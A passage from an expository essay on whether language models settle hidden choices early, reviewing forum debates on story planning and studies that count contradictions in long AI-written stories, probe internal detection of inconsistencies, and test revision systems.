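The models can use a written choice, and nothing about their design prevents them from encoding an unwritten one, but they don't seem to make an unwritten choice when asked. Their training may explain this. Someone predicting the transcript of a human game can't know which number the player has in mind until the player reveals it. The best prediction spreads the probability over the numbers people tend to pick, and next-token training rewards that.

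Asking a model for its secret can also mislead researchers about what, if anything, it had chosen. Luo and colleagues asked models at different points in a game which item they had chosen, and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice had ever existed, and almost none when the prompt supplied one. The question adds text, so the answer comes from activations that didn't exist before it was asked.

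### Does ChatGPT have a plan at "Once upon a time"?

The same issue came up in a dispute about stories on the forum LessWrong. Benzon (2023), in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word*, argued that the whole course of a story is in place when ChatGPT begins it. In separate sessions, he kept getting stories with the same five stages: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He compared ChatGPT to a jazz musician who improvises the notes of a solo but knows when it has to end.

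One critic objected that ChatGPT has no state outside the text. Any plan it has at "Once upon a" must be rebuilt from scratch at "Once upon a time", and could change completely with the next word. The critic added that if a person wrote the first half of a typical ChatGPT story, ChatGPT would presumably finish it in the usual way, although it couldn't have planned the beginning.

Another commenter pointed out that when the model processes "Once upon a time", the values for "Once upon a" are exactly the same as before, and the model only adds a new set for "time". The phrase "from scratch" is therefore misleading. If the earlier activations contain part of a plan, that part remains, though later text may override it.

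A third participant asked Benzon to imagine telling ChatGPT to think of a number from 1 to 100 and reply "Ready". The participant believed that no number would exist yet and that different questions could lead to different numbers. Benzon thought this was probably right. Someone then asked why a story should be any different, and one answer was that nobody interrupts a story with new input. The participant replied by having the model write both sides of the game, so that there was no outside input but the questions still depended on random draws. The other commenter agreed that the model would not have chosen a number at "Ready", except at temperature zero, but thought it would still have something like a plan for the conversation.

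By this stage the two sides mostly agreed about the computation but disagreed about the word "plan". Benzon came to describe the plan as spread across the model's weights and reassembled for each token. His five stages are good evidence that the prompt made one kind of plot very likely. But like the recurring lighthouses, they don't show that ChatGPT had settled any detail of a particular story, such as whether the hero's brother would betray her.

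### From games to a story written in one turn

An unwritten choice can be easier to keep in a story than in these games. When a model writes a story in a single turn, the activations from the first paragraph remain available through the last. If the model reasons before it starts, it can also name the culprit in its reasoning and refer back to it throughout. A story written chapter by chapter over several turns is more like hangman. If the system deletes the reasoning between turns, chapter two could point to a different culprit than chapter one.

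A story's text also records the model's random draws. The opening of a mystery differs from run to run, and a detail such as a nervous butler or an unpaid debt may make one suspect more likely long before the model names anyone. This makes the text a little like the coded record that Shanahan and colleagues mention, though it need not be intended as one. The reply "DONE" is the same in every run, so it can't carry a choice that differs between runs. A number from 1 to 10 is also an unusually arbitrary choice, while a story's prompt and characters usually make some endings more natural than others.

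In stories, as in these games, a model's claim to have made a choice is poor evidence that it has. If a chatbot stops halfway through a mystery and says it has already chosen the culprit, asking for the name adds a question to the text and may lead the chatbot to choose one only then. A better test is to sample many continuations without that question, as Wagner and colleagues did with their detective stories.

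## Contradictions and changes of course in long stories

In the guessing games, a model could switch to a different secret because the secret appeared nowhere in the text. A fact stated in a story is harder to change. A model writing a story in a single pass can only add tokens, so once it has written that the victim drank poison, it can't remove those words. Later passages can agree with them, reinterpret them or contradict them, and researchers have started to count the contradictions.

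### What can happen to a written fact

Suppose we learn on the first page of a story that Nora's brother Felix drowned ten years ago. The story may keep this fact, so that on the last page Nora leaves flowers at the harbour. A twist may explain it away, with Felix turning up alive and confessing that he faked his death to escape his debts. The narrator may correct it: "I said ten years, but I've counted again and it was twelve." In a silent contradiction, Felix phones in chapter six to borrow the car, and nobody remarks that he is supposed to be dead. The story may also drop the matter. If the first page raises the question of why Felix took a boat out in a storm, and the story never mentions him again, nothing contradicts the drowning, but the question is never answered.

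A twist and a contradiction can start with the same sentence. When Felix phones after his apparent death, the reader can't yet tell which it is, and the model may not have settled it either. A model could write the phone call by mistake and then invent the faked death to explain it, and the finished story would look planned. A twist is therefore poor evidence that the model settled on it early.

Writing a fact down also doesn't quite bring it to fixation. If Felix returns in 3% of the continuations from the first page, the probability that he is really dead is 0.97.

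### Counting contradictions in 2,000 stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit of contradictions. The team used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to turn stories from seven public collections into ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a minimal set-up, 432 an opening to continue, 422 an outline to expand, and 395 a beginning and an ending to connect. Even a prompt with an ending can leave the outcome open. One requires a last scene in which a young man has decided whether to tell his new girlfriend about his ex, but doesn't specify what he decides.

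The researchers sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. Factual errors concern appearances, names and numbers. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes, and eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". Timeline and plot errors include clashing dates, a character in two places at once, and important plot elements that drop out of the story. The other categories cover characters (what they remember, know and can do), the story's world (its rules, customs and geography) and narrative style.

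An automated checker, also based on o4-mini, searches each story for one category at a time. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and records both quotations and an explanation for each contradiction. The score is the average number of errors per 10,000 words. For $N$ stories, where story $i$ has $e_i$ errors and $w_i$ words, it is

$$\text{CED} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e_i}{w_i/10{,}000}.$$

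To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports matched a deliberate error. Two professional web novelists found about 14% on average, but they earned a dollar a story and read all 200 in two days, so a careful reader would probably do much better. The checker can't tell an intentional twist from a mistake, so it might count Felix's return as an error.

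| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| Grok-4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2-2509 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5-Reasoning did best, with about one recorded error in every 11 stories. The scores at the bottom of the table partly reflect the formula, which averages the error density of each story, so a single error in a 500-word story counts as 20 errors per 10,000 words. LongAlign-13B made 0.20 errors per story, which would come to about 1.2 per 10,000 words if all its stories were pooled.

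Errors of fact and timeline were the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.224 errors of fact and 0.128 timeline errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.017 errors about characters. The benchmark therefore mostly measures mistakes in details, which may not affect how a story ends.

### Length, position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues report that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. The true growth may be steeper, because checkers seem to miss more errors in longer texts. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a different model to judge whole stories of 20,000 and 100,000 words. Its counts averaged 3.7 contradictions in the shorter stories and 9.3 in the longer ones, only 2.5 times as many in five times the text.

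They then asked the judge to check roughly the last 10,000 words of each story against everything before and report only the contradictions that surfaced there. In stories written chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories to 9.4 in 100,000-word stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 9.2 to 11.8. The end of a long novel therefore had about 30% to 40% more contradictions than a short story, although it had far more earlier text to contradict.

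In *Lost in Stories*, six of the seven subtypes of error reported in detail appeared, on average, 34% to 49% of the way through a story. The facts they contradicted had appeared, on average, 20% to 24% of the way through. The seventh subtype, confused narrative perspectives, came much earlier, at 12%. The position of errors is therefore less clear than the paper's summary suggests, since the summary places contradictions mostly between 40% and 60% of the way through.

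An average near the middle doesn't necessarily mean that errors cluster there. If every pair of passages in a story were equally likely to contradict each other, the earlier passage would on average come a third of the way through and the later one two-thirds. The recorded contradictions come earlier than that. Models may make more mistakes in the first half, or the checker may report early contradictions more readily than late ones.

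The researchers also measured how uncertain two Qwen3 models were about the next token. In the model with 4 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors, 19% higher than the average of 1.07 bits over whole stories. In the model with 30 billion, it averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors, 12% higher than the 1.14 bits over whole stories. They conclude that a model tends to make wrong choices when it is uncertain.

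That goes beyond the data. Passages with errors probably contain more names, dates and numbers than the average passage, and these are hard to predict even in a consistent story. A fairer comparison would use consistent passages that also state a name or a date. High token entropy also doesn't show that a story element is unsettled. A model may split its probability between "blue eyes" and "pale blue eyes" while giving little probability to green.

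### Does it help to supply an ending?

Most models made more errors when the prompt gave only a minimal set-up, and these prompts produced the worst score for 21 of the 33 systems in the full results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.670 on them and between 0.387 and 0.498 on the other three kinds. GPT-5-Reasoning was an exception. It scored worst, at 0.188, on prompts with both a beginning and an ending, and scored 0.110 on those with only a set-up.

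Prompts that supplied only an opening often did at least as well as those that supplied both an opening and an ending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.387 with an opening alone and 0.402 with both, and GLM-4.6 scored 0.311 and 0.437. The benefit may come from having established characters and facts to refer to, rather than from knowing how the story ends. The four kinds of prompt also came from different source stories, which may not have been equally difficult.

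### Newer models and a stricter judge

None of the models in the table is newer than 2025. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with the same checker, but used only 20 of the prompts and required stories of at least 12,000 words. GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.079, Qwen3.5-Plus 0.330 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.660, while GPT-5 scored 0.204 under the same conditions. Given the length of the stories, GPT-5.4-nano's score corresponds to two errors in 20 stories and GPT-5's to five, a difference that could easily be chance.

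The numbers are much higher with a different judge. Wan and Chen used 100 of the prompts and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro look for errors. When models wrote stories of about 10,000 words in one go, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 6.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about nine times as high here as in the other study. The prompts and lengths differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from the judge and its instructions. In a check on 20 stories, the judge reported nearly three times as many errors after a change only to how its instructions marked the chapters to examine, and about the same share of the reports were correct.

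The stricter judge caught all 120 contradictions that the researchers planted in stories, but it also falsely reported a contradiction of the type being tested in a quarter of the 24 cases where they had planted two compatible statements. Scores from one judge can still show which of two models is more consistent, but not how many contradictions a typical story contains. GPT-5-Reasoning's one error in 11 stories is probably a large undercount. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

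### Do models notice a contradiction?

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether models register contradictions in stories. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological studies of human readers. The two versions of a story differ only in an earlier passage, which conflicts with a later sentence in one version and not in the other. In the conflicting version of one story, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger.

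Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters all gave the key sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story. For Llama-3.1-70B, in the original stories about character traits, the sentence's average perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) rose from 6.3 to 11.7. For a ten-token sentence, this would make the contradictory version about $(11.7/6.3)^{10} \approx 500$ times less likely. Models use the same probabilities when they write, so this is some evidence that they tend to avoid such contradictions in their own stories.

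Linear probes at the end of the key sentence told the two versions apart with 80% to 96% accuracy. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. With 50 stories, random guessing has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the lowest scores are close to chance. As with the dip in the middle of a response in the animal experiment, the model may still be able to retrieve the information through attention.

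The researchers point out that the probes could be responding to surprise, which a good twist also causes, rather than to incoherence. The probes could also be picking up something about the earlier passage, the only text that differs between the versions. Applying them just before the key sentence would test this second explanation, because the story doesn't yet contain a contradiction at that point.

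The models' explicit judgments were weaker. When the researchers asked for a coherence rating from 1 to 7, Llama-3.1-70B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.5 and the contradictory ones 4.6, the largest gap of any model. Qwen2.5-7B gave both 6.6. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.2 and 5.0, but a Llama model trained to reason averaged 6.2 and 6.0. In its reasoning, Qwen3-8B sometimes found fault with harmless details, such as a man who goes for walks and also does other workouts.

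The probes detected conflicts with a setting, such as wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, more easily than conflicts with a character's traits. People took about the same time to read the key sentence in both kinds of story. Dress codes are general knowledge, but Mary's diet is established only in her story, so de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge than on what the story has established. If so, models may contradict characters more easily than settings. The comparison used only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other, and the models were reading stories, not writing them.

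### Revising a draft

A model can go back and change a story if the system around it allows this. Wan and Chen built a system that writes a novel chapter by chapter from a fixed outline and keeps a structured record of the characters, past events and unresolved promises. The model sees earlier chapters only when it looks them up, and it can replace passages in them to fix factual errors, up to three times per chapter.

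The models rarely made corrections. In stories of about 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 2.3 on average and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.1, although the judge reported about seven contradictions per 10,000 words in the final chapters of both. Some of those reports will have been false alarms. The models may also have changed course in private reasoning before submitting a chapter, and the count of corrections would not include those changes.

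Models make more repairs when a program locates the problem for them. The ConWriter system compares each new scene with a record of the story so far and has the model rewrite any conflicting sentences before adding the scene. For stories of at least 12,000 words, this cut the error scores of all three newer models by about half or slightly more. Both systems repair only inconsistencies, so neither tests whether a model would abandon a planned ending for a better one.

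A model that reasons before it writes can change course before the story begins. It might plan for the uncle to be the murderer, notice that he was abroad at the time, and choose the choirmaster instead. The correction would appear in the reasoning but not in the story. Written plans can also make an ending harder to guess, so readers may learn little from the story alone about when the model chose the choirmaster.

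The ConStory-Bench results include two models with separate reasoning versions. Qwen3-235B scored 1.447 without reasoning and 0.559 with it, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 1.603 without and 0.959 with it (lower is better). The reasoning versions wrote longer stories, so they didn't do better just by writing less. But the versions may also differ in training, and the scores don't show whether the models used their reasoning to plan the story, check it or change it.

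None of these studies follows a choice from the point where a probe detects it to a later revision. One could have a reasoning model plan many mysteries and train a probe to predict the final culprit after each sentence of the plan. The interesting cases would be plans that name one culprit and later switch to another. If the probe predicted the new culprit before the text gave any reason for the switch, that would be evidence that the change began in the activations. Otherwise, the model may have switched only because of something it had just written.

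### Why contradictions don't refute early fixation

A model that changes a character's eye colour partway through a story may still have settled the ending on the first page, because fixation concerns one element at a time. For example, after the first page, 99% of a model's continuations might end with two sisters reuniting, even though the model never settles which sister is older. The elder sister could then become the younger one halfway through, and the reunion would still take place. Conversely, a model can stay consistent without having settled on a culprit, like the Bulls-and-Cows host with no secret number.

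A model can also lose track of something it had settled. Wan and Chen describe a novel about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. The model wrote it from a running summary, without access to the earlier chapters. In one chapter, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later puts her birth at "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives the date as 6 February 1963. The model would probably have repeated 1961 if it had been given the original sentence, but the system had replaced the earlier text with a less accurate summary.

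A more careful record doesn't always prevent this, since it preserves wrong facts as well as right ones. In a horror story written with Wan and Chen's own system, a character called Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter becomes Bishop Haldane four chapters later and keeps the new name.

In a single pass, the earlier text remains available, but chance can still cause a contradiction. Suppose a character has blue eyes, and each time the story mentions them there is a 2% chance that the model makes them green. The colour is close to fixed at every mention. Yet over 20 mentions, the chance of at least one slip is

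$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

A third of the stories would then contain a contradiction, even though the model gives the right colour 98% of the time.

Resampling from just before the eyes turn green could tell these cases apart. If the eyes stay blue in 98 of 100 continuations, the contradiction was an unlikely sample. If they turn green in half, the colour was not fixed at that point. Resampling from just after the first mention of blue eyes would then show whether it had ever been fixed.
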